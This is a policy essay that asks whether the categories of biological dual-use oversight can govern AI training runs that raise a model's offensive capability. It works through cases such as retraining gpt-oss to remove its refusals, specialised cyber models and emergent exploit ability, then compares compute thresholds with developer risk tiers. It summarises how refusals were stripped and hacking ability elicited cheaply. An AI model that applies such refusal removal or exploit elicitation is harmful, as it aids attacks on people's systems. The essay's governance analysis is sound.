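The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download and retrain. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at most several million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then retrained a nearly finished checkpoint of the larger gpt-oss model as such an attacker would.

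The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with dangerous requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with some tuning it kept its general scientific ability. They then trained it further in biology, using a web browser and tasks related to creating biological threats, and in cybersecurity, using capture-the-flag exercises in a simulated environment. They mainly compared it with o3, an earlier OpenAI model whose weights are not public and which OpenAI had rated below High in both fields.

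On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on all the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, its slight gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and no version overtook o3. In five simulated networks that required chaining several attack steps together, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

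Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser. Neither could improve cybersecurity scores much, because the original model never refused those tests and browsing seldom helped it solve them. The failures in cybersecurity came mostly from poor general working habits, such as bad time management and giving up too soon. These findings suggest that the run added much less new ability in biology than the raw scores imply, although the researchers credit it with some.

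OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, without advancing the frontier. The study contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the original weights, but the company did not publish the retrained ones. OpenAI was judging its own product, and the researchers acknowledged that a determined attacker might do better for several reasons, including the small training sets and simple tools they had used. They also had not retrained the rival open models in the same way, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become, which made gpt-oss look worse by comparison.

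Whether this was an offensive training run depends on the attacker's budget in the definition. If a likely attacker has only a few hundred dollars, the run counts as offensive, because the retrained model is more capable in biology than anything that attacker could have made from gpt-oss. If the attacker has millions, the run counts as elicitation, which is how the researchers describe it. In both cases, a thief who copied the retrained weights would have saved the cost of the work.

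### Case B: training on attacks to build a tool for defenders

A developer may train a model on hacking tasks so that security teams can find flaws before criminals do. Reinforcement learning suits such tasks because the grader can usually tell whether an attack worked. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) notes that this clear signal of success is common in cybersecurity and makes it easy to improve a model by repeated practice.

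OpenAI's cyber models are the nearest public examples, although its announcement of GPT-5.6-Cyber does not name the training method. OpenAI trained that model to find previously unknown flaws, develop exploits, and refuse fewer requests. It outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on some of the tasks OpenAI trained it for, but OpenAI rated both models High rather than Critical.

The successor, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents it as a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first because of fears that criminals would misuse it. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to ETV Bharat's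 *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). OpenAI called this a relative improvement of 51%.

Much of that improvement probably did not come from the specialised training. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes the new model as an Astra model, and The Insider reports that Astra itself scored 42.4% on the test. The new model scored 6.1 points higher than Astra, a gain of about 14%. The other 10.3 points are Astra's lead over the older specialised model, so a general-purpose model had already overtaken one trained for hacking.

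Some of the remaining 6.1 points might reflect refusals, which can decide the results of tests like these. ETV Bharat reports that on another test, RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and Astra refused every one. But refusals do not explain all of GPT-6 Cyber's advantage. OpenAI said the specialised model beats Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

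The specialised training also seems to have made the model more likely to stay within its authorised scope. Without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber touched services outside that scope in 0.07% of tests, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber Critical, the rating it had already given Astra. In both generations, the specialised model received the same rating as the general model it resembled. A rule that applied only when a run moved a model to a higher level would not have covered either run, even though their immediate purpose was to improve attacks.

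### Case C: hacking ability that nobody asked for

General training can also raise offensive capability unintentionally. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software. Writing for the company in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) said that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities and attributed them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work independently.

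That statement is narrower than some accounts of it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic's wording rules out a deliberate effort to produce the ability to find and exploit flaws, but the coding tasks may have included security work, since repairing flaws is an ordinary part of programming. The company's researchers say that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. If so, a developer could not easily have produced one ability without the other.

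Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 several hundred attempts at turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. Its later model, Mythos Preview, succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. Anthropic also ran both models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure each could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview gained full control of ten programs. A later article, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), called Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits "a step-change over previous frontier models".

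These figures compare two successive models, and Anthropic may have changed many things between them, so they do not isolate the effect of one training run. Outside testing does support the finding that the model was highly capable. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. The testers had told it to attack and given it network access, so their result is evidence of its ability but provides little evidence about whether it would attack on its own initiative.

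Anthropic could have foreseen some increase, given how quickly scores were rising across the industry, but its size was harder to foresee. Carlini and colleagues recall that only a month earlier they had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

### Case D: a biological model trained on human viruses

A biological sequence model learns to predict missing or following parts of DNA, RNA or protein sequences, much as a language model does with text. Suppose a laboratory trains one on viruses that infect humans, to help vaccine makers anticipate new variants. The same predictions could help someone choose changes that would make a virus harder to treat.

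Unlike a chatbot, the model in this hypothetical case only completes sequences. It has no conversation in which to refuse, so removing refusals is hardly an issue, and it takes no actions of its own. The question is whether it materially helps a person make a weapon, which depends as much on the person's laboratory skills as on the model.

Offensive capability is also harder to measure in biology than in cybersecurity. A tester can run a suspected exploit against a practice computer and see at once whether it works. To confirm that a sequence model can design a more dangerous virus, someone would have to make the virus, and the 2026 policy would bar federal funding for an experiment with that aim. Testers must therefore rely on indirect measures, such as how well the model predicts the known effects of mutations. A high score shows that the model has learned something about human viruses,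 but not that its designs would work.

A reviewer can examine the choice of training data in advance. A developer who adds human virus sequences to the data presumably expects the model to get better at predicting them. The gpt-oss result is a reason to be cautious about the size of the effect, though gpt-oss was trained on text and may be a poor guide to models trained on sequences.

### Case E: better tools for the same weights

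A model's offensive capability in use can rise without any training run. Wei and colleagues studied what an attacker could do with an open-weight coding model and eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36. They tried five ways of improving the model's performance, four of which left its weights unchanged. None relied on outside expertise or a stronger model.

Their main test used 36 tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students. The unimproved system solved an average of 58% of them with one attempt at each. Within the budget, the researchers raised that score by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%. The method that produced the largest gain did not change the model's weights.

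However, the baseline allowed only one attempt, while the best result allowed repeated attempts. Repeated attempts fairly represent an attacker who can practise on a private copy of a program. They are less representative of an attack on a live system that locks out an intruder after a failure, which the researchers recommend assessing separately.

Their fifth approach, fine-tuning on only 33 examples of successful work, also fitted within the budget. The resulting model beat the original on hacking tasks it had not practised, however many attempts the researchers allowed. Training it for twice as long made its answers less varied and lowered its scores when it could try many times.

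Wallace and colleagues found much less room for improvement in the cybersecurity part of their study. None of the extra techniques they tried on gpt-oss added more than four percentage points. This is most likely because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools and work through long tasks, whereas Wei and colleagues started from a model with more untapped capability. The professional exercises were also harder than the high-school ones. The benefit of elicitation therefore varies widely between models, and nobody can tell how large it will be for a given model without trying.

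### Where the grounds disagree

The table applies the three grounds to the five cases. Case A has two rows because its results differed between its two fields. "Purpose" means the immediate aim. Scores are not comparable across rows because the rows use different tests. The figures for case D are invented.

| Case and test | Before | After | Purpose | Measured result | Foreseeable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
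| A, biology: written questions about creating threats | 0%, because the model refuses | Above the expert level of about 20% | Yes | Partly: much of the gain is lost refusals | Yes |
| A, cybersecurity: simulated networks, no hints | 0% | 0% | Yes | No | Yes, but it did not happen |
| B: ExploitGym, Astra and GPT-6 Cyber | 42.4% | 48.5% | Yes | Yes, modestly | Yes |
| C: working Firefox exploits, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | 2 | 181 | No | Yes | The direction, but hardly the size |
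| D: predicting the effects of mutations (invented) | 30% | 60% | No | Uncertain without laboratory work | Yes |
| E: high-school hacking tasks | 58% | At least 81% | No training run | Yes, with the same weights | Yes |

A rule based on purpose would cover the gpt-oss study, which produced no clear gain in hacking ability, and miss Mythos Preview, which was nearly a hundred times as successful as its predecessor at one kind of attack. Purpose is still useful to a reviewer because it is known before the run begins, and a developer who rewards a model for successful attacks should expect that it may learn to carry them out. But purpose would be a poor sole test, because the harm depends on what the model can do, whatever the developer intended.

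Measuring a model's offensive capability is the test most closely tied to the harm, and it is the natural way to decide after a run whether the run was offensive. But a reviewer cannot use it to decide whether to let the run begin, and in case D it may not give a firm answer even afterwards.

That leaves only foresight to cover cases C and D in advance, and how many runs it covers depends on what developers are asked. If they are asked whether some increase is likely, the answer for a new general model will nearly always be yes, and a reviewer would have to examine almost all advanced AI development. If they are asked whether the increase will be large enough to matter, far fewer runs would qualify, but developers would have to predict the size of the increase, which Anthropic's experience suggests they do badly. Biologists face the same difficulty with "substantial risk", but they can at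 least narrow the question to one organism and a few listed outcomes, whereas a general training run changes thousands of abilities at once.

Case E falls outside any rule about training runs, however well the rule defines them. The developer may carefully test the weights and find them acceptable, but someone else may later get much more capability out of them for the price of a restaurant meal. A capability measurement is valid only for the tools and techniques the testers used, so it needs repeating as those improve, even if nobody trains the model again.

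## What the existing categories miss in a training run

The 2026 policy requires biologists to foresee dangerous results, and foresight is also the best chance of catching an offensive training run before it starts. It would save a great deal of work if the biological categories could cover AI training as they stand, or with a few words changed. For that to be possible, five things that are more or less true of dangerous biology would also have to be true of training:

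- there is a dangerous agent, which a rule can list or define;
- the work is a bounded experiment;
- experts can foresee the outcome;
- the institution depends on public money;
- the danger arises only when somebody makes something physical.

### A dangerous agent

Every version of the US system has required a biological agent, beginning with the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012). The 2026 policy dropped the list of agents but kept that requirement.

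Software and model weights fall outside the U.S. Government definition of an agent because they are not microorganisms or infectious material. They fall outside it even though the harms it lists include the deterioration of equipment, supplies or "material of any kind", which fairly describes what some cyberattacks do.

A new policy could replace "biological agent" in the old one with "model". Model weights are easier to define than a virus, since a computer can quickly confirm that two copies are identical, but it is harder to define what makes them dangerous. A virologist can compare an altered virus with its parent on a single property, such as transmissibility. Anyone comparing two models must also specify the tools, the attacker's budget and how refusals are treated, or the result means little.

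Grinbaum and Adomaitis made a fuller attempt, rewriting all seven types of experiment in the advisory board's 2007 paper to apply to language models. For example, they replaced resistance to treatment with unpredictable or undetectable behaviour, a wider range of hosts with a fall in cost that lets more people misuse a model, and a more susceptible host population with a society that relies more on generated text.

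The translation loses the comparison that made the original list useful. Each biological category describes how an experiment changes an agent, but most of the rewritten categories describe language models in general. All seven therefore apply to the whole field, and a committee could not use the rewritten list to distinguish a run that teaches a model to break into networks from one that teaches it Portuguese.

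### A bounded experiment

A grant proposal has aims, methods, named staff and an end date. The 2026 policy allows for surprises, but it still treats the project as the unit of review. A training run also has boundaries, since it starts from particular weights, uses particular data and environments, and stops. But a model's abilities build up over many runs, which may belong to different people. One company might publish a general model, another might fine-tune it on code, and a third might fine-tune the result on exploits, without any single contribution looking large.

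European regulators have had to decide where one model ends and the next begins. The European Union's main law on AI, the EU AI Act, came into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Commission (2025) later published guidelines on which general-purpose models it covers. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* quotes the guidelines' rule that a model's life cycle starts with the large pre-training run, here called initial training. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), anything the original developer does to the model afterwards, even fine-tuning it for a specialised purpose, belongs to the same life cycle and never creates a new model. An outsider who modifies the model can become the provider of a new one, but only if the modification is large.

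The same training can therefore have a different legal status depending on who does it. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility for a model, but a reviewer can't use it to decide when to look at the model again. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work, would presumably count as the same model as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Expert foresight

The 2026 policy excludes experiments whose dangerous outcome experts consider highly unlikely. In biology, this exempts most experiments with most microbes, because they have no serious prospect of producing a worse pathogen. But no expert could call it "highly unlikely" that a new flagship AI model will be better at hacking. Applied to AI training, the exclusion would exempt small or specialised runs but almost no large ones.

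The policy also relies on people with expertise relevant to the research, and it is unclear who they would be for a training run. In biology, these experts work at many universities and can judge a colleague's proposal from its methods. The people who know most about how a given mixture of data and training environments will affect a model usually work for its developer, and much of what they know is a trade secret.

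Even biologists have struggled with instructions about likelihood. Grinbaum and Adomaitis recall guidance that had scientists consider "credible" or "plausible" scenarios, as well as "highly unlikely but still credible" ones, across fourteen categories of damage. They think such language suited regulators and courts better than laboratories, and that this is partly why the advisory board's recommendations had little lasting influence on science.

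### Public money

Dual-use review in the United States is mostly a condition of accepting a grant. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping all DGOF research by US entities would take "additional statutory action". An interagency working group is to explore new laws, regulations or other measures, including some for privately funded research. Until one of these exists, the prohibition applies only to federally funded research.

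The policy does indirectly cover some privately funded research. An institution that accepts federal life-sciences funds must also look for DGOF and potential DGOF research that others pay for, and report it once a year to its main federal funder. In its 2024 policy, the US government similarly instructed agencies, where the law allowed, to make their grantees oversee such research and report the number of studies.

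The policy only strongly encourages companies that accept no federal funds to follow it, and warns that not doing so "may affect future eligibility for federal funding and contracting". The reference to contracting could matter for AI, because few leading developers need research grants but many would like to sell to government agencies. Those agencies could in principle make dual-use review a condition of a purchase, but that would take a new rule, because the warning concerns only the biological research that the policy describes.

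Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept that funding is a weak point in their proposal. They note that private corporations pay for most generative AI, so the usual means of control are missing, and that a developer could work in secret or in another country. Pending changes to biosafety rules would not provide those means either. NIH (2026) describes its draft policy on biohazards as another condition of an award, and the policy applies only to laboratory research at institutions NIH supports.

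Private funding need not be a permanent obstacle. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes rules that apply only to federally funded research from rules on select agents, which bind anyone who holds a listed agent, regardless of who funds the work. Congress could impose a similar duty on anyone who trains a certain kind of model, if it could define that kind.

### Something physical

The 2026 policy exempts "in silico" research, which takes place entirely on a computer, as though the danger begins in the laboratory. The exemption explicitly covers designing new forms of biological agents as well as building models, and it ends only when a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent.

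The one exception is research that involves an entity of concern, meaning research in a country of concern or research outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. The exception depends on who does the work and where, not on what the model can do.

Research on a computer model falls outside both definitions because they require research with a biological agent, and a computer model contains none. The words "not prohibited" might not exempt it from review on their own, since the policy does not prohibit potential DGOF research either. Wain-Hobson also reads the passage as accepting research that stays on the computer unless an entity of concern is involved.

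A sensible argument for this exemption in biology is that a virus design cannot infect anyone until somebody makes the virus. That takes skill, equipment and usually synthetic DNA from a supplier, so the authorities can still intervene at that stage. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. The signatories also warned that AI might erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from people who want them. If they are right, the laboratory stage will become a weaker safeguard as models improve.

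Cyberattacks have no physical production stage, so an attacker can run a working exploit as soon as a model has written it. The assumption that danger begins with a physical product is therefore defensible for a model that designs viruses but plainly wrong for one that attacks computers.

The policy's only provision for computational risks is the planned group of agencies on AI and biology. The policy directs the group only to "monitor advancements", although Nextgov describes it as an oversight body that will review how people use and develop the technology. The policy sets no deadline for convening the group and gives it no power to examine or stop a project.

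The 2024 policy went further, at least on paper. Its voluntary guidance mentioned AI by name and encouraged institutions to oversee in silico research, whoever paid for it, that could produce models "directly enabling" the design of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent or toxin. Institutions would weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should take place, and if necessary plan how to share the results and datasets.

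The guidance probably changed little, since it was voluntary and President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy in May 2025, a year after its release. The guidance, as worded, also didn't cover hacking or, perhaps, most general-purpose chatbots. Still, it encouraged institutions to consider the danger before researchers built a model, and the 2026 policy has no equivalent provision.

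### The five cases under the 2026 policy

None of the five test cases falls under the 2026 policy's prohibition or its independent review. The table gives the reasons. Its last column shows how the policy would apply if "model" replaced "biological agent" in the text, assuming the developer accepts federal money and the result could seriously harm society.

| Case | The policy as written | With "model" instead of "biological agent" |
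|---|---|---|
| A: retraining gpt-oss to measure the danger | Outside: no biological agent and no federal award | Prohibited, because the run seeks a dangerous ability |
| B: training a hacking tool for defenders | Outside: not life-sciences research | Prohibited, for the same reason |
| C: hacking ability from general training | Outside: not life-sciences research | Independent review beforehand; prohibited once tests reveal the ability |
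| D: a model trained on human viruses | Not prohibited: purely computational, unless it involves an entity of concern | Independent review at least, since experts would expect a gain |
| E: better tools for the same weights | Outside: no biological agent and no training run | Unclear, since the weights do not change |

Changing one word would produce odd results. The policy would forbid the gpt-oss study, which tested whether publishing the weights would be safe, even though it found no clear gain in hacking ability. Yet the policy would let Anthropic begin training Mythos Preview after a review. The word "achieves" would eventually apply to that model too, and Anthropic would have to halt the work and notify the authorities within 24 hours, but the weights would already exist.

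Case D comes closest to being covered by the current policy. The definition of life-sciences research includes bioinformatics, so a laboratory with a federal grant would have to check its virus model against the definitions and confirm the result in writing. The laboratory could truthfully declare that the project was neither DGOF nor potential DGOF, train the model and publish the weights. If another group later applied for a grant to make one of the viruses the model had designed, the policy would cover that experiment but not the model. The first laboratory could lose its funding if it built the model in a country of concern, though the weights would be equally dangerous wherever it was built.

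Only one part of the policy fits case E. Researchers whose project has passed independent review must halt it if "the research or context changes" in a way that raises the risk. Cheap new tools for an old model are such a change of context. But the duty ends with the project, and people may keep improving tools for published weights for years.

### How far the older definition stretches

The 2026 policy is only one version of dual-use review. The older definition of dual-use research of concern, which refers to "knowledge, products or technologies", is much broader, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue that it does not exclude information technology or AI.

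They are right about the wording. Weights are a product, a training recipe is knowledge, and a model that can break into well-defended networks may threaten national security. The definition could cover all five cases, even case E, because better tools for an existing model are also a technology. Later official wording, given in the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*, refers to technologies that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification". This fits an open-weight model fairly well, since an attacker can remove its refusals with a little further training.

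The concept of dual-use research is not inherently biological, but that does not mean its definition can determine which AI projects need review. In biology, the definition never had to do this alone, because each policy also specified an agent, a set of outcomes and a source of funds. Without those criteria, the definition covers almost any capable general-purpose model.

In *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology*, Undheim (2024) hypothesizes that "most, if not all" AI development needs to come under dual-use review immediately. His evidence is a literature review in which several papers mention dual use or warn about AI. He mainly cites Grinbaum and Adomaitis for the idea of extending the review system to AI. These papers show that other researchers share his concern, but not that the system could handle the extra work. NIH sent too few projects for departmental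 review to provide evidence that the system could.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis think much of the label's value is symbolic and political, and that it need not lead to rigid regulation. Most of their recommendations, such as testing models for misuse, watermarking their output and dividing responsibility among everyone involved, take effect during or after development. Only their advice to evaluate datasets clearly applies before training, and it is mainly about bias and quality. They argue for taking AI seriously as a dual-use technology but do not propose a way to decide whether a particular training run should go ahead.

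### Counting computation instead

Legislators who wrote rules specifically for AI mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and avoided defining a dangerous model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025), the Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

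President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also described dual-use models by their abilities, such as helping non-experts make weapons or enabling powerful cyberattacks, but the reporting requirement relied on the compute thresholds until officials could write better technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

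The great advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it in advance. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* says that under the guidelines developers should do so before initial training starts, and notify the EU's AI Office if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵. They can count the processors and hours they expect to use or work from the model's design. For a typical language model the second method is roughly:

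operations = 6 × number of weights × fragments of training text

A model with 32 billion weights and 20 trillion fragments of text would therefore take about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

A compute trigger also covers general training that isn't meant to increase offensive capability. In case C, a flagship model would almost certainly exceed the EU threshold whatever its developer's purpose. A compute trigger therefore works well for identifying the largest general models, but it tends to miss small runs that make an existing model more dangerous.

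Wei and colleagues' experiments show how small such a run can be. Their budget was eight hours on one processor, and processors of that class perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Everything they did within the budget, including the fine-tuning that improved the model's hacking, therefore took at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations in total.

| Trigger | Operations | Size compared with the eight-hour budget |
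|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | 10²³ | About 3,500 times |
| US order of 2023: biological sequence data | 10²³ | About 3,500 times |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | About 350,000 times |
| US order of 2023: other models | 10²⁶ | About 3.5 million times |

The EU has a separate test for people who modify someone else's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they take on a provider's duties only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the number of weights stays the same, that threshold is equivalent to training on a third as much text, or nearly 7 trillion fragments for the model trained on 20 trillion. Fine-tuning that model on 100 million fragments, already a substantial set of examples, would use about 0.0015% of the threshold amount.

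If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original took, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. Wei and colleagues paid at most $4.50 an hour for their processor. At that price, with the processor running at 40% of its top speed, reaching the higher limit would cost about $10 million. Even a well-funded attacker like the one in the gpt-oss study, who had several million dollars at most, could therefore stay below it.

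The Commission accepted this gap deliberately, because it did not want every small company that adapts a model to take on the duties of a major developer. The one-third figure is also only an "indicative criterion", according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so a regulator could perhaps argue that a small run qualified. Lawyers writing on Technology's Legal Edge say they have seen institutions use a fairly small set of examples to quickly change what an open-weight model could do. They give no measurements, but Wei and colleagues' result makes the claim plausible.

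Legislators could close the gap by adding the original model's compute to that of every later modification. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. But once a model is over the limit, this method treats a run that teaches it a friendlier tone the same as one that teaches it to write exploits. The EU's life-cycle rule has a similar effect on the original developer. In cases A and B, OpenAI's duties would depend on the size of the model it started with, whatever the extra training added. No method of counting training compute covers the improved tools in case E, because they need no training.

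Biological models are even harder to catch with a threshold on training computation. A coronavirus genome has about 30,000 letters, so a million genomes would contain 30 billion. If each letter counts as one fragment, training a model with 7 billion weights on all of them once would take about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations. The 2023 order set a lower threshold for biological models because they can be dangerous at a smaller size, but this training run would use just over 1% of that amount. A laboratory interested only in human viruses could therefore have stayed well below the threshold. The EU rules would probably not cover such a model at any size, since it generates neither language nor images.

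### Counting revenue

California's law and New York's RAISE Act also include a test of company size. Their heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A revenue test is easy to check, and it spares universities and small firms that could not afford a compliance department.

A revenue threshold is a sensible way to decide who can bear the cost of regulation, but it provides no information about a training run. A new company can spend a billion dollars of its investors' money on a model before it earns anything. A university laboratory that trains a model on human viruses would fall below the threshold, and so would a security start-up that turns an open-weight model into a capable hacking tool.

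## Risk tiers assigned before the work and capability measured afterwards

Legislators use computing power and revenue as stand-ins for danger, while developers' own safety policies sort models more directly, by what they can do. Each policy sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a comparison by an association of leading developers, explains that the policies use capability because it tracks risk more closely than computing power does and is easier to measure than risk itself.

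A laboratory can choose a biosafety level before it starts work because it knows the agent and the procedure. For a known strain of flu, for example, other researchers have already recorded how it spreads and how sick it makes its hosts. A developer planning a new model has no such record, because the model does not exist yet. The model's tier is usually based on tests run after some or all of the training.

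### Anthropic's safety levels

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which the company "modeled loosely" on the US biosafety levels. Level 1 was for plainly harmless systems, such as a chess program. Level 2 was for the models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model reached level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what search engines and textbooks already allowed, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4 but promised to do so before training any level 3 model.

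At the UK's AI Safety Summit, Anthropic explained the need for such levels by imagining a car industry in which any new car model might suddenly develop a dangerous power. Its levels therefore required the company to apply certain safeguards if an AI model showed certain abilities.

Anthropic itself pointed out a weakness in the biological analogy. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, but the higher AI levels would cover systems that nobody had built, so the company could not yet specify safeguards for them.

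A second difference is that biology has separate scales for the organism and for the laboratory's precautions. Anthropic meant an ASL number to name a set of safeguards, but it also called a model with the matching abilities an "ASL-3 model". Because the same number described both the model and the safeguards, the training procedure had no separate rating. A plan to train a model on software exploits would have started at the same level as a plan to make it more polite.

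Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in May 2025, the company could store or release a model that was far enough below the thresholds for level 2, or one that had crossed them if the level 3 safeguards were ready. If a model needed safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would promptly reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. It needed that provision because it might learn a model's level only after creating the model, whereas a competent laboratory installs sealed cabinets before it grows Ebola virus.

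Anthropic has since stopped organising its policy around levels. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for a strong argument, backed by analysis, that the risk is low. Safety engineers call this kind of structured argument a safety case. Anthropic made the change because it could not specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It concedes that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument.

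Two of the policy's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns the automation of research. None concerns hacking, so Claude Mythos Preview, the model in case C, has no cybersecurity tier under its developer's policy, although Anthropic considered it dangerous enough to restrict access.

Anthropic publishes its arguments in Risk Reports every three to six months, with extra analyses for some models in between. If it decides that a model it uses internally poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model may stay in use throughout that time.

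Tests had become less decisive even before the change. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the reports as more transparent but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. This is a serious limitation because an outsider can repeat a test more easily than they can check an argument based on confidential evidence.

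### High, Critical and "uplift"

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers. A model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with Critical capability could create new ways. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards for a High model before releasing it. Only a Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

Of these policies, OpenAI's comes closest to assigning a tier in advance, with its working assumption that every new model could reach High in cybersecurity. But the policy imposes requirements during training only at the Critical tier, not at High, and OpenAI has assigned Critical by testing a model that already exists.

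Google DeepMind's equivalent is "Cyber uplift level 1", where "uplift" means the help a model adds to what people could already do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model reaches this level if it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This definition is closer to actual harm than a test score is, but a tester would have to estimate both what the model can do and how many attackers would use it. Meta instead names outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network. The same model could therefore fall into different tiers at different companies.

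The Forum reports broad agreement that two abilities should have a threshold: helping unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out whole attacks without human help. Developers have not agreed on how much help counts as "significant" or how much evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

| Scheme | What determines the tier | When it is known |
|---|---|---|
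| Biosafety level | The agent and the procedure | Before work begins |
| Anthropic's safety levels, 2023 to early 2026 | Tests on a model | During or after training |
| Anthropic's current policy | A written argument about existing models | At regular intervals, with some extra analyses |
| OpenAI: High, for cybersecurity | A presumption, followed by tests | Before training |
| OpenAI: Critical | Tests and expert judgment | Once a strong enough model exists |

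### How GPT-6 Astra reached Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it did, making Astra the first OpenAI model to be rated Critical.

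A model reaches Critical if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems on its own, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's first piece of evidence was Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the company worried that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also developed working attacks that used unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

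This is strong evidence of ability, but the threshold refers to "many" systems, and OpenAI's public examples come from one kind of browser and one operating system. The company may have had more evidence that it did not publish. Either way, someone had to judge that the results were enough to meet the threshold.

The earlier announcement probably mattered more for safety than the final designation, because OpenAI applied stricter controls as soon as it could not rule out Critical capability. The 2026 biological policy similarly requires independent review when there is a "non-trivial likelihood" of a dangerous outcome. However, the biological judgment comes before the experiment, whereas Astra already existed by 6 August, and OpenAI had presumably been guarding it as a High model.

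### What ten attempts can establish

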